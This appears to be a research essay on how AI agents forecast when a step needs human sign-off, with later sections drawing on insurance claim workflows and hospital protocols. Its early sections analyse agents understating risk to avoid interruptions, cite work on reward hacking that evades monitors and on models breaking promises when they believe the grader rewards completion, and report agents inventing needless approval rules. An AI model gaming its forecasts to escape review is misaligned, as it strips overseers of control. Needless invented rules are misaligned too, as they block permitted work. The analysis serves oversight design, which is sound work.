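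If an agent understated risk to avoid interruptions, its forecasts would cluster just under the 0.3 threshold, with none between 0.3 and 0.5, and the steps in that cluster would need sign-off much more often than forecast. If developers retrained the agent with a threshold of 0.4, the cluster would move to just under 0.4. Ignorance, misapplied knowledge and leniency would not explain why the cluster moved with the threshold.

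#### Misses that nobody audits

The calculation so far assumes that someone checks every step. Suppose the company checks every flagged step but audits only a share, a, of the unflagged ones, and leaves the rest out of the score. Understating then pays when

aw[(p − t)² + p(1 − p)] < c + wp(1 − p)

If a = 0.1 and the other numbers are unchanged, the agent gains by understating any estimate from 0.3 to about 0.99. Even if the agent loses nothing from interruptions, the range still extends to about 0.95, because every flagged step exposes it to a penalty for inaccuracy, but only one in ten unflagged steps does.

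The incentive changes again if the company counts unaudited steps as not needing sign-off. It would then count a step with p = 0.40 as needing sign-off only 4% of the time, so the agent's best report would be 0.04.

The remedy is to weight each audited step by 1/a, as the company does when it estimates recall. An audit happens with probability a and counts 1/a times as much, so the expected penalty returns to its full size. The range shrinks to 0.3–0.5, and c accounts for the rest.

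The weighting makes individual rewards noisy, though. If the agent gives a probability of 0.29 to a step that needed sign-off, the ordinary penalty is 0.71², or about 0.5. With a 10% audit rate, the weighted penalty is zero nine times out of ten and about 5 the other time. The agent may need many more training examples to learn from such a signal.

### Whether training makes agents respond

The derivation shows what training would reward but doesn't show what agents have learned. The closest evidence is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output.

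Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required choosing between finishing the job and keeping an explicit promise.

In one training run of OpenAI's o3, a late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about the grader came to influence the model's behavior more during training. The run included no safety training, so these figures do not describe a released product.

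An agent like the late version might lower its forecasts if it believed its grader disliked interruptions. However, the experiment didn't involve forecasts, and the effect hasn't appeared in every model tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

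Training could also lower forecasts without the agent having any beliefs about its grader. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that become more common during training although the reward doesn't target them. It tracks them with the Price equation, which George Price devised to describe changes in gene frequency under natural selection. In a simplified case, where training makes each kind of run more common in proportion to its reward,

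change in average forecast = covariance of forecast and reward / average reward

Suppose half of an agent's runs have an average forecast of 0.10 and the other half 0.30. The runs with low forecasts finish 80% of the time and those with high forecasts 60%, because reviewers are sometimes away. If finishing earns a reward of 1, the covariance between forecast and reward is −0.01 and the average reward is 0.7. One round of selection then lowers the average forecast from 0.20 to about 0.186, although nobody rewarded low forecasts directly.

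Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could use it to test whether rewarding agents for finishing tasks makes them forecast less need for sign-off. The mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to emerge. Neither shows that agents understate the need for sign-off, but both are reasons to measure forecasts throughout training, not just at the end.

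### Plans that need less authority

An agent can also avoid interruptions by choosing a plan that needs fewer of them, as Prudentia does when it asks a user to vouch for an email before reading it. This is often desirable. If the refund agent can correct an address with a tool that edits a single record, it has no reason to use one that can rewrite the whole database. Using the narrower tool lowers the agent's forecast for the step because it makes the step less risky.

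*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes showing agents a price for authority. In its example, read permission has a weight of 1, write permission 3, and permission to administer a system 9. The price rises as an agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as holding private data and being able to publish after reading untrusted text. For an agent repairing a software build, the price would be 93 units if it read the code first and held write access for only six minutes, and 240 if it requested both permissions for 20 minutes at the start.

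These numbers come from a simulation with chosen settings, and the proposal leaves open whether agents would respond to such prices. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version on eight models and 544 tasks in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*. Each task came with six tools, three standard and three more powerful, and any of them could do the job. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call worked. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B.

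| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every standard one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Each tool's privilege level and cost | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. The model would try all three standard tools, get three errors and then turn to a powerful one, even though retrying a standard tool would have worked. Instructing models to retry or stay at the same privilege level prevented more of these cases. Labels with irrelevant information in the same format, such as response times, didn't reduce the early use of powerful tools in any of the eight models, so the content of the labels mattered.

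Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used the powerful tools in any condition, but it also finished only about 20% of tasks without extra help, because it usually tried each standard tool once, reported the errors and stopped.

To tell whether lower forecasts reflect a better plan or understated risk, the company has to check how many steps actually needed sign-off. Suppose an agent's forecasts for 100 steps average 0.20, and 20 of the steps need sign-off. After developers tell the agent that interruptions are expensive, its forecasts for the next 100 steps average 0.10. If 10 of those steps need sign-off, the agent has found plans that need less approval. If 20 still do, it has lowered its forecasts without reducing the need for approval.

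The company should check whether human review would have been useful, as well as whether its rules required sign-off. If an agent splits a refund to stay under an approval limit, its forecast that sign-off is unlikely to be needed is correct under the rules, but a reviewer might have been just as useful as for the unsplit refund.

### Asking without need

Agents also make the opposite error and ask for approval that nobody requires. When an agent's history becomes too long, the agent writes a summary and continues from that alone, which can lead to such requests. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for invented rules in these summaries. In one case, an agent wrote that its next step was to request approval to publish a draft on an internal wiki, although it was free to publish without it.

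On new tasks, at least 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's contained an invented restriction. Many invented restrictions seem to have started before the summary. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent had already speculated in its reasoning that the action might need approval, after the system prompt had told it, "Some actions need approval."

Chu replaced that sentence with one explaining that approval is necessary only when the rules or the user's request require it. Agents then made needless requests in 112 of 1,920 runs, down from 278. They requested approvals that the task required in 1,015 runs, compared with 1,030 before. In a second test on different tasks, requests for required approvals again barely changed, and the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%.

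A planning prompt that vaguely mentions approvals might inflate sign-off forecasts in the same way. The clearer sentence worked in tasks where the rules or the request named every required approval. If a company has unwritten rules, the same sentence might discourage approval requests that the company wants. Chu did not test this case.

The models were small and the tasks artificial. Simply removing the invented restriction from the summary also had little effect in Chu's main test, reducing the runs in which agents asked for confirmation from 126 to 119 out of 148. But agents that ask for unnecessary approvals are evidently not avoiding every interruption, so a correction that raises all of an agent's forecasts could make some of those forecasts less accurate.

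Chu also found a rarer and more dangerous error, in which summaries listed an approval as valid after the person had withdrawn it. The agent sometimes acted on that approval. The harness should therefore keep its own record of approvals and withdrawals, so the agent doesn't have to rely on its notes.

### Remedies

#### A separate forecaster

A separate forecaster can help with leniency and misapplied knowledge. Tang and colleagues used one component to rewrite the situation as an abstract description, then a second copy of each model to criticise the proposed actions. Across eight models, the average share of cases in which agents acted safely rose from 14% to 69%. Adding safety guidelines to the agent's own prompt raised it to only 45%. A forecaster could similarly rewrite a step such as "free up disk space" as "delete files without checking who uses them" before giving a probability.

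All the test cases were risky, so the 69% doesn't show how often the second copy would object to harmless actions. A copy of the same model also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. For that, the company needs a different model, a written policy or a person.

The separate forecaster should be rewarded only for accuracy, regardless of whether the task finishes. The planning agent shouldn't be rewarded for low forecasts either, since it could learn to write vague plans that look harmless. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general form of this danger in training, in which a model penalised for the cheating that a monitor detects can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

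#### No penalty for being stopped

If c is zero and the audits have the right weights, honest forecasts minimise the loss at every probability. To remove c, the company shouldn't count time spent waiting for a reviewer towards the agent's time limit, or count a justified refusal of consent as a failed task. The company can still limit the number of pauses by raising the threshold, because the threshold is part of the harness, not the agent's reward.

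Penalizing the agent only for needless pauses is a weaker remedy. It reduces the expected penalty for flagging a step from c to c(1 − p), so with the earlier numbers the agent would still understate probabilities between 0.3 and about 0.45. The squared penalty already discourages forecasts that are too high, so the extra penalty isn't necessary for accuracy.

If developers can't remove c, they can draw a new threshold at random for each training plan. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent doesn't know it when it forecasts. A forecast of q then leads to an interruption with probability q, so the expected loss, apart from a constant, is

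w(p − q)² + cq

Suppose an agent's penalty is w times the squared error of its forecast, plus c if the forecast exceeds a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and triggers an interruption. If the agent believes a step has probability p of needing sign-off, it minimizes its expected penalty by reporting q = p − c/(2w). With w = 1 and c = 0.04, it would understate each forecast by only 0.02, except for those already close to 0. The harness could correct this small, uniform bias by recalibrating the forecasts. But random thresholds would leave some high-risk steps unflagged, so developers should use them in simulated training tasks or behind run-time gates.

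#### Audits

Audits remove the advantage of giving a low forecast to a step that nobody would otherwise check, provided the agent can't predict which steps the auditors will choose. But if auditors overlook a certain kind of mistake, training will favour low forecasts for the steps where it occurs, and weighting the audits won't help because the recorded outcomes are wrong. Audits reveal low forecasts whatever the cause, but an agent only has a reason to change its answers when it expects an audit if it has an incentive to understate risk.

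#### Rewards for correct escalation

Developers could also reward an agent for involving a person at the right time. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* describes training Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, this way. The reward weighted completing the task at 0.60, gathering sufficient evidence at 0.20 and correct escalation at 0.10. The heaviest penalty, weighted at 0.75, was for actions that the environment blocked, which gives the agent a reason to ask before it attempts something forbidden. To pass an escalation task, the agent also had to give evidence for why it involved a person.

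On 500 new tasks, the agent from the best of three training runs finished successfully without using excess authority in 98.5% of attempts, compared with 64.4% before training. On a smaller test set, the three training runs scored 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3%, compared with 61.7% for the untrained model. On the outside benchmark that Parkinson and colleagues also used, the best version chose excessively powerful tools about as often as before training (45.0%, compared with 45.2%) unless the prompt told it to limit its privileges.

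The researchers didn't test the escalation reward on its own, so it may have contributed little. Such a reward could also create a new distortion. Suppose the agent earns a bonus h for each flagged step that does need sign-off, and interruptions cost nothing. If p is below t, raising the forecast to t pays when

w(t − p)² < hp

With w = 1, h = 0.04 and t = 0.3, the agent would overstate any probability between about 0.21 and 0.3. Rewarding correct escalation may be a good way to teach an agent when to ask, but its forecasts need a proper scoring rule with no bonus for crossing the threshold.

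### An experiment to isolate the incentive

None of these studies varies only whether the agent's own rating triggers an interruption. An experiment that did would show directly whether agents lower their forecasts to avoid being stopped.

The agent would first write a plan, which the harness would freeze so that a change of plan couldn't explain a change in the forecasts. Copies of the agent would then continue from that point and answer the same question, such as "What is the probability that company policy requires sign-off for this step?" The researchers would randomly give each copy one of three further instructions:

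- The work will pause at every step rated 0.3 or higher.
- The work will pause at every step rated below 0.3.
- The harness will store the ratings, and they will not affect the work.

If agents try to avoid interruptions, their ratings should be lower when high ratings cause pauses and higher when low ratings do. If any mention of a pause makes them more cautious, their ratings should rise in both cases. Researchers need to ask the same question each time, because an agent that thinks it is deciding whether a pause is worthwhile might reasonably consider the delay. They could also learn which ratings were more accurate by having a program label the steps according to the written policy.

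The sample does not need to be huge. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, about 400 independent ratings per group give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.05. With ten steps per plan and a correlation of 0.2 between ratings within a plan, each group needs about 1,120 ratings, or 112 plans. Having copies rate the same plans under all three instructions should reduce that number.

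Finding no difference would be hard to interpret, because the agent might recognise the instructions as a test. Højmark and colleagues saw models do this when a prompt stated the grader's preferences, which is one reason they used invented documents instead. Researchers could adapt their method by training one copy of the agent on documents claiming that graders penalise interruptions, and another on documents claiming that they penalise missed steps. They could also train two copies on the same tasks, with an interruption cost of 0 for one and 0.04 for the other. If the derivation is right, only the copy trained with the 0.04 cost should produce forecasts that cluster just under the threshold.

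## Evidence from business workflows

Long before AI agents existed, companies were deciding in advance which steps of a job needed a person. Many run routine jobs, such as approving loans, through workflow systems, which pass each case from one step to the next and record what happens. These records show how often people had to get involved and how predictable this was.

### Designed and unplanned human steps

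To set up a workflow, a designer draws a process diagram. In BPMN, a common notation for these diagrams, software carries out a "service task" alone, while a "user task" needs a person. The designer can also add conditions, such as an approval limit that might send refunds over $500 to a user task called "approve refund" and the rest straight to payment.

This human step is part of the workflow's design. Anyone who reads the diagram knows where sign-off can occur, so the only uncertainty is which branch a case will take.

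Other cases go to people because something unexpected happens. *SmartPM* (2018) explains that designers can add routines for the exceptions they anticipate, but too many routines obscure the main process. Authorised employees therefore need to be able to change individual running cases to deal with problems nobody foresaw. *Exceptions in Business Processes in Relation to Operational Performance* (2017) points out that these unplanned steps are also harder for employees, because companies build their forms, manuals and software for the normal flow.

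In the refund example, the sign-off at step 4 was planned, because company policy requires approval for payments. The conflicting contracts at step 2 led to an unplanned sign-off. The sign-off for the tax entry was only partly planned, since policy required approval for any tax entry but nobody knew that this job would include one.

### Predicting how a case will continue

Predictive process monitoring uses records of finished cases to predict what will happen in unfinished ones. *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual method, which starts from an event log. Each row of the log gives a case number, an activity, a time and often other data, such as an amount.

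Researchers create training examples by cutting each finished case short at different points. A loan application with 30 events gives one example containing only the first event, another containing the first two, and so on. They label each example with what happened later in the case, convert it into numbers (such as how often each activity has occurred so far) and train a model on these labeled examples. They test the model on shortened versions of other cases, preferably more recent ones.

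The training label depends on what the model is meant to predict. A model that predicts the next activity can warn that an approval built into the process is coming up, while one that predicts the outcome can forecast the reviewer's decision. A third type of model predicts deviations from the rules. *Predictive Compliance Monitoring in Process-Aware Information Systems* (Rinderle-Ma, Winter and Benzin, 2022) proposes predicting a case's future activities first and then checking them against the company's rules. An agent could use the same method to forecast when rules will require sign-off.

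### Loan applications

Two of the most widely used public logs come from the Business Process Intelligence (BPI) Challenges of 2012 and 2017. According to *Enhancing the Accuracy of Predictors of Activity Sequences of Business Processes* (2023), both record loan applications at the same Dutch lender, the first from October 2011 to March 2012 and the second from 2016 to early February 2017. The first log contains 13,087 applications and the second contains 31,509.

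An application in the 2012 log can end in approval, denial or cancellation. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) describes how researchers turn these outcomes into three yes-or-no questions. Teinemaa and colleagues tested predictions after each event, up to 40 events for the 2012 log and 20 for the 2017 log. Averaged over these points, their strongest type of model had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.70 on the three 2012 questions and about 0.8 on the three 2017 questions. The models are now old, but the results show that predictability can differ a lot between two logs from the same lender.

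The earliest predictions are most like forecasts made at plan time. On the 2012 log, AUROC unexpectedly fell as the models saw more events. Teinemaa and colleagues found that some applications were both short and easy to predict, and these had finished before the later test points, leaving only the harder ones. Any comparison of an agent's early and late forecasts therefore has to use the same steps.

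Outside lending, *From Data Lifting to Continuous Risk Estimation* (2026) shows the expected improvement in predictions about patients as more events are recorded. The AUROC was 0.642 after one event, above 0.77 after about 20 and 0.942 after 50. Some of this improvement may also come from a change in which cases remain at the later points.

Results for different "prefix lengths" don't always show how early a model can predict. *Time-Aware and Transition-Semantic Graph Neural Networks for Interpretable Predictive Business Process Monitoring* (2025) reports next-event accuracy of about 85% on the 2012 log with five events and 78% with ten or twenty. But it lists 249,113 examples of length two for 13,087 applications. Each application has only one opening pair of events, so the examples must come from all stages of an application. The figures suggest a few recent events are enough to predict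 the next one, but they don't show how accurate the model is at the start of an application.

A model can also score well late in a case because the log already shows the outcome. To avoid this, *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) tests predictions on the 2017 log after 30 events and removes any application whose outcome is visible by then.

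#### Language models on the same logs

*Revisiting Predictive Process Monitoring in the Age of Foundation Models* (Fertig, Kirchdorfer and Sesterhenn, 2026) compared small language models with neural networks trained only on the log. The table shows how often each predicted the next activity correctly, across all stages of an application.

| Model | 2012 log | 2017 log |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: always the most common activity | 23% | 15% |
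| LSTM (a neural network that reads events in order) | 78% | 85% |
| Transformer trained only on the log | 76% | 86% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 64% | 81% |

In about a quarter of their errors on the 2012 log, the language models predicted that the application had ended when it hadn't. The two networks trained only on the log never made this error. An agent that made the same mistake while planning would leave out later steps, including some that need sign-off.

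The 23% and 15% baselines are easy to beat. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) uses a stricter one, which predicts whatever activity most often followed the last one in past cases. On five of seven logs, this baseline matched or came close to language models with up to 4 billion parameters. The learned models did clearly better on the other two, which were both loan logs. The paper leaves accuracy at different prefix lengths to future work, so neither study shows how well language models predict at the start of a case.

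Both studies also gave the language models activities as codes rather than text, so the models could not draw on background knowledge about loans. A planning agent, by contrast, can read the application and the lender's policy. The results are therefore weak evidence about what current agents can forecast, but they show that a simple count of past cases is a baseline worth including.

### An insurer that sorts claims on arrival

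New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), makes a prediction much closer to plan time. Since September 2018, its software has decided as soon as a claim arrives whether it needs staff involvement. The software can accept a claim or refer it to staff, but cannot decline one.

ACC (2018) reports that before the change, staff had to review all of the roughly two million claims a year. They accepted over 96%, including about 90% that needed no further information. The review seems to have benefited only a small share of claims.

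In the new system, fixed rules send certain claims to staff, including specialist types such as injuries caused by medical treatment. A statistical model scores the rest by estimating the probability that ACC would accept each claim. The diagnosis affects this score much more than all the other inputs combined. A second model accepts simple claims that score just below the threshold for acceptance, because ACC considers them too cheap to benefit from further review. If a claim lists several diagnoses and any of them scores too low, the whole claim goes to staff.

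ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2022) includes an October 2019 internal review of the system's first year. About 95% of claims were not specialist types, and the system eventually accepted about 90% of these automatically. If nothing else had required a person, about 86% of all claims (0.95 × 0.90) would have gone through without one. The actual figure was about 60%, because many claims needed manual work before they were ready for the models. The causes of this work were outside the review's scope.

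Forecasting which claims needed a staff decision would therefore have missed much of the human work. An agent may make the same mistake in its plan if it forecasts approvals but not the missing documents and passwords that also stop the work.

#### How many mistakes the system missed

Each week, ACC staff audit about 650 automatically accepted claims and pass any doubtful ones to specialists. Of 37,000 claims checked, the specialists declined seven, or 0.02%. Most of the seven described an accident that could not have caused the injury, which the models had no way to detect. This resembles the conflicting contracts in the refund plan, where the problem lay in what the documents meant.

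If "needs a person" means that staff would decline the claim, these figures allow a rough estimate of precision and recall. Staff decide about 14% of claims. If ACC still declines 4% of all claims, staff decline about 28% of the ones they decide, which is the precision. Less than 0.02% of all claims are accepted automatically when they should have been declined, so recall is over 99%. The audit may miss some errors, because specialists see only the claims that the first checker doubts, but even with ten times as many errors, recall would be about 96%.

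ACC accepted many needless referrals in return for very few missed claims. Its success also depended on good data, since it built the models from 12 million past claims and most injuries are easy to classify.

Automation made the human steps more important for planning. The share of claims approved within an hour rose from under 20% to 65%, but the average approval time fell only from 14 hours to about 12.5. If both figures cover the same claims, the other 35% must have taken at least 34 hours on average.

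### When rules or cases change

At first, ACC's system automatically accepted only 70% of non-specialist claims. The referrals overloaded staff, so ACC lowered the thresholds after four weeks and again in early 2019, which raised the share to 90%. With 40,000 to 50,000 new claims a week, referrals for low scores fell from roughly 11,000–14,000 a week to 4,000–5,000, although the injuries had not changed.

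A forecaster that had learned the old referral rate of 30% would have overestimated the new rate by 20 percentage points. A forecast of each claim's score would still have been useful, because ACC could have compared it with the new threshold. This is another reason for an agent to forecast the size of a refund as well as the need for sign-off.

Incorrect inputs also created work for people. Doctors and other providers often ticked the box for a treatment injury by mistake, and the rules sent those claims to the specialist team. Wrong referrals fell during 2019 after ACC trained large providers and improved its software. An agent reading the same forms would need data on how often the box is ticked by mistake, as well as the rule itself.

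Past decisions can be unreliable too. ACC used other models to fill in the cause of each accident, which staff had previously entered by hand. The recorded causes shifted noticeably, partly because staff had been inconsistent and the models had learned from their entries. ACC had to revise 31 of the 229 models. The recorded causes don't affect whether ACC accepts a claim, but inconsistent approval records could distort sign-off forecasts in the same way.

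Rules that a model infers from past decisions may also need frequent updating. *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (2023) processed the loan offers in the 2017 log as a stream and inferred rules for two decisions. The rules were right 78% and 91% of the time on average, but the program had to infer them again 19 times as the data changed. One condition for an offer to be accepted in the last version was a credit score above 324, and earlier versions used other values.

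In the worst case, a relationship found in older cases reverses in newer ones. Every method that Teinemaa and colleagues tested on one set of hospital cases had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. High values of one blood measurement went with one outcome in the older cases and the opposite outcome in the newer ones.

The share of cases that run without a person also varies widely between fields. The German state of Baden-Württemberg processed only 18% of its income tax cases fully automatically in 2025, according to a government reply published by the state parliament (Landtag). It selects these cases with a risk-management system. In neighbouring Bavaria, the state audit office (ORH) found that a similar system still had defects more than ten years after its introduction. ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) recommends improving the underlying data soon.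 A company therefore has to measure its own sign-off rate rather than use one from another field.

### Applying the methods to agents

Business workflows repeat the same few steps thousands of times and leave a labelled record of each case, although the labels may be missing where nobody checked. An agent's plan may be new, but it often contains familiar steps, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, so a company can pool records by type of step.

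ACC had to deal with a similar problem because its forms allow more than 80,000 diagnoses, many of them rare. When it has few past claims for a diagnosis, it starts from the overall acceptance rate and adjusts it according to how many claims it has seen. A company could do the same for steps. Suppose 10% of all steps need sign-off, and the company has seen two tax amendments, both of which did. If it gives the overall rate the weight of ten observations, the forecast for the next amendment is

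(2 + 10 × 0.10) / (2 + 10) = 0.25

With a threshold of 0.3, the agent would not flag the step, even though every tax amendment so far had needed sign-off. ACC avoids this problem by always sending claims with very rare diagnoses to staff. An agent could likewise flag any consequential step of a type it has rarely seen.

Another of ACC's methods inflates predicted probabilities, which must be corrected before agents use them. Only 4% of past claims had been declined, so ACC raised their share in the training data to 15% to give the model enough examples. This multiplies the odds of a decline by (15/85)/(4/96) = 4.2. Developers who train a sign-off forecaster this way have to divide its odds by 4.2 afterwards, which turns an output of 50% into 19%.

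Workflow predictors also have an easier task because the designer has already fixed the possible steps. An agent chooses its own steps and may depart from them. It may also have an incentive to avoid interruptions, which a separate model like ACC's lacks because it has no work of its own to finish.

Good predictions help only if people respond to them usefully. *What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?* (Dees, de Leoni and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at a Dutch financial institution that predicted which cases would go wrong. The predictions were based on past data, but people chose the interventions by judgement, and Dees and colleagues conclude that the interventions needed evidence too. Flagging step 2 of the refund plan would have helped only if the reviewer had known to look at the contracts.

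## Evidence from clinical protocols

Hospitals also have to decide in advance when someone may act alone. A nurse gives many treatments without asking a doctor, and a junior surgeon looks after patients overnight while the senior surgeon is at home. Written protocols specify when they should call for help, and researchers have checked how often they do. Danish anaesthetists record a forecast for each patient before a procedure, which is the closest human parallel to a scored sign-off forecast.

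### Standing orders

A standing order lets a nurse start a treatment, such as a vaccination, for any patient who meets certain conditions, without a doctor's order for that patient. Under *Standing Orders* (2021), an advisory opinion from Washington State's nursing regulator, the Nursing Care Quality Assurance Commission, such an order should identify the condition it covers and any exceptions, give exact doses, specify who may act on it, and describe when the nurse must contact the medical provider immediately. A nurse who wants to deviate from the order has to consult an authorised practitioner.

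A standing order works much like the finance manager's standing approval of small refunds. The nurse and the doctor both know what would make a call necessary, even though nobody knows in advance which patients will require one. The order resembles a conditional forecast, such as "sign-off if the total exceeds $5,000", except that the doctor also consents in advance to the ordinary cases.

### A protocol with call triggers

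Hospitals in England use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) to decide when a nurse should call a doctor about a patient who may be getting worse. The nurse takes a set of measurements, gives each one points for how abnormal it is, and adds up the points. The table shows the points for an invented patient, based on *The NEWS scoring system* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017).

| Measurement | 6 p.m. | Points | 10 p.m. | Points |
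|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 94% | 1 |
| Receiving extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 0 | 112 | 0 |
| Pulse | 96 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.3°C | 1 | 38.4°C | 1 |
| Total | | 3 | | 5 |

The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out what a nurse must do at each National Early Warning Score (NEWS). With a total of 1 to 4, the nurse decides whether to check the patient more often or call someone. At 5 or more, the nurse must immediately inform the medical team and request an urgent assessment. At 7 or more, the nurse must inform a doctor of at least specialist registrar level, and a team with critical care skills must assess the patient.

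The nurse must also tell the medical team if any single measurement scores 3. A patient who is newly confused but otherwise normal has a total score of 3, the same as the patient in the table at 6 p.m., but only the confused patient's nurse has to tell the team.

The protocol also covers missing information. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020), a nurse who can't tell whether a patient's confusion is new should assume that it is. If she has the equipment for a measurement but can't get a reading, that alone should trigger an immediate response. A company could similarly require an agent that can't open one of several contracts to ask someone instead of working from the others.

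Doctors can set a different threshold for a particular patient, such as someone with chronic lung disease whose score is always high. Any concern about a patient should prompt an urgent review, whatever the score.

### How often staff make the required calls

Staff don't always call for help when a written rule requires it. In *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients*, Considine, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023) examined records from 36 wards in four Australian hospitals. Each of their 10,383 audits covered one patient over 24 hours. In 2,680 audits, the patient had met a written trigger for a call, but staff had recorded the required call in only 723 (26.8%). For the more serious triggers, which require an emergency team from intensive care, they had recorded it in 31.9%. Half the wards had taken part in a six-month programme to improve the response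 to such patients, but it made no significant difference.

How often nurses made the call varied by trigger. Going by the figures for the less serious triggers, staff called in 68% of audits with a high temperature (117 of 172) but only 7% of audits with reduced consciousness (22 of 313). Hospital policy required a call in both situations. Some of the drowsy patients may have been that way for a long time, and nurses may have seen little point in calling about them. Nurses also often treated patients themselves, for example by giving medicines a doctor had already ordered, so a missing call did not always mean nobody had responded.

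The rate was even lower in Nottingham. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) covers respiratory patients there in the evenings, at night and at weekends. Of 8,971 sets of measurements with a score of 5 or more, 586 (6.5%) led to an urgent medical review. This is not a compliance rate, because the same patient could score 5 several times in a night, and the hospital let experienced nurses filter out alerts when, for example, a treatment plan was already in place.

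Another 101 reviews took place when the score was below 5. As a forecast that a doctor will review the patient, a score of 5 or more has a precision of 6.5% and a recall of 85% (586 of 687). Nurses appear to have used information that the score leaves out. NEWS2 adds two points for any amount of extra oxygen, whether or not the patient's need is rising. Among patients receiving the most oxygen, 16.0% of measurements led to a review if the patient's need had just risen, compared with 4.7% if it was stable.

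Doctors changed the treatment in 57.6% of the reviews, but in only 38% of those at a score of exactly 5. The proportion was higher both above and below that score. Gonem and colleagues suggest that nurses often called at 5 because the protocol required it, whereas they called at lower scores because they were really concerned. If a company sets a fixed threshold for its agents, many of the least useful pauses might likewise occur just above it. The company should also let agents ask about a step that no rule covers.

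The score's benefit to patients is unclear. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a systematic review, found only low-certainty evidence that using the score reduces deaths in hospital. The apparent reduction came from studies that compared hospitals before and after they adopted it, without a control group.

### Anaesthetists' forecasts of difficult intubation

Under general anaesthesia, patients usually stop breathing for themselves, so the anaesthetist often passes a tube into the windpipe, which is called intubation. If intubation is difficult, the patient may go without oxygen for too long, so it helps to know beforehand which patients will need special equipment or a more experienced colleague.

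Anaesthetists in Denmark examine the patient's airway before the operation and record in a national database whether they expect a difficult intubation. Staff later record how the intubation went, and it counts as difficult if it took more than two attempts or a change of equipment. Nørskov, Rosenstock and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy of anaesthesiologists' prediction of difficult airway management* (2015), compared the forecasts with the outcomes in 188,064 cases.

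The anaesthetists had not anticipated 3,154 of the difficult intubations, or 93%. They had predicted difficulty in 929 cases, and it occurred in 229 of them. So

Precision = 229 / 929 = 25%

Recall = 229 / (229 + 3,154) = 7%

(The paper's abstract gives a total of 3,391 difficult intubations, eight more than this sum, but recall is still 7%.)

The forecasts were more informative than the recall suggests. Fewer than 2% of intubations were difficult, and difficulty was about 14 times as common when the anaesthetist had predicted it as when they had not. But anaesthetists predicted it for only about one patient in 200, so they missed nearly all the difficult cases. Scoring each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0 gives an AUROC of only about 0.53. A forecaster who gives useful warnings can therefore have an AUROC close to chance if they give very few. Probabilities might have distinguished between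 the patients who got a "no", but the anaesthetists weren't asked for them.

Some good forecasts prevent the difficulty they predict. An anaesthetist who expects trouble may use advanced equipment from the start, and the intubation may then go smoothly. When Nørskov and colleagues counted such patients as correct predictions, the share of difficult intubations that were unanticipated fell from 93% to 75%, which would put recall at 25%. True recall is probably between 7% and 25%, since some of these patients would have been easy to intubate anyway. The same person could also make the forecast and record the outcome, which a company should avoid when it scores an agent.

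#### Trying to improve the forecasts

One possible reason for the low recall is that Danish hospitals had no standard way to assess an airway. In *Effects of using the Simplified Airway Risk Index* (2016), Nørskov, Wetterslev and colleagues tested whether a structured score would help. The index combines seven risk factors, including how far the patient can open their mouth and whether they have been difficult to intubate before. The researchers randomly assigned 28 anaesthesia departments to use the index for every patient or to continue as usual.

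The index did not reduce unanticipated difficult intubations, which made up 2.38% of cases in the departments that used it and 2.39% in the others. Departments using the index predicted difficulty more often (4.32% of patients, compared with 2.73%), but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the trial's design. Anaesthetists could disregard the index, so the trial tested the effect of introducing it rather than how well it predicts when everyone follows it.

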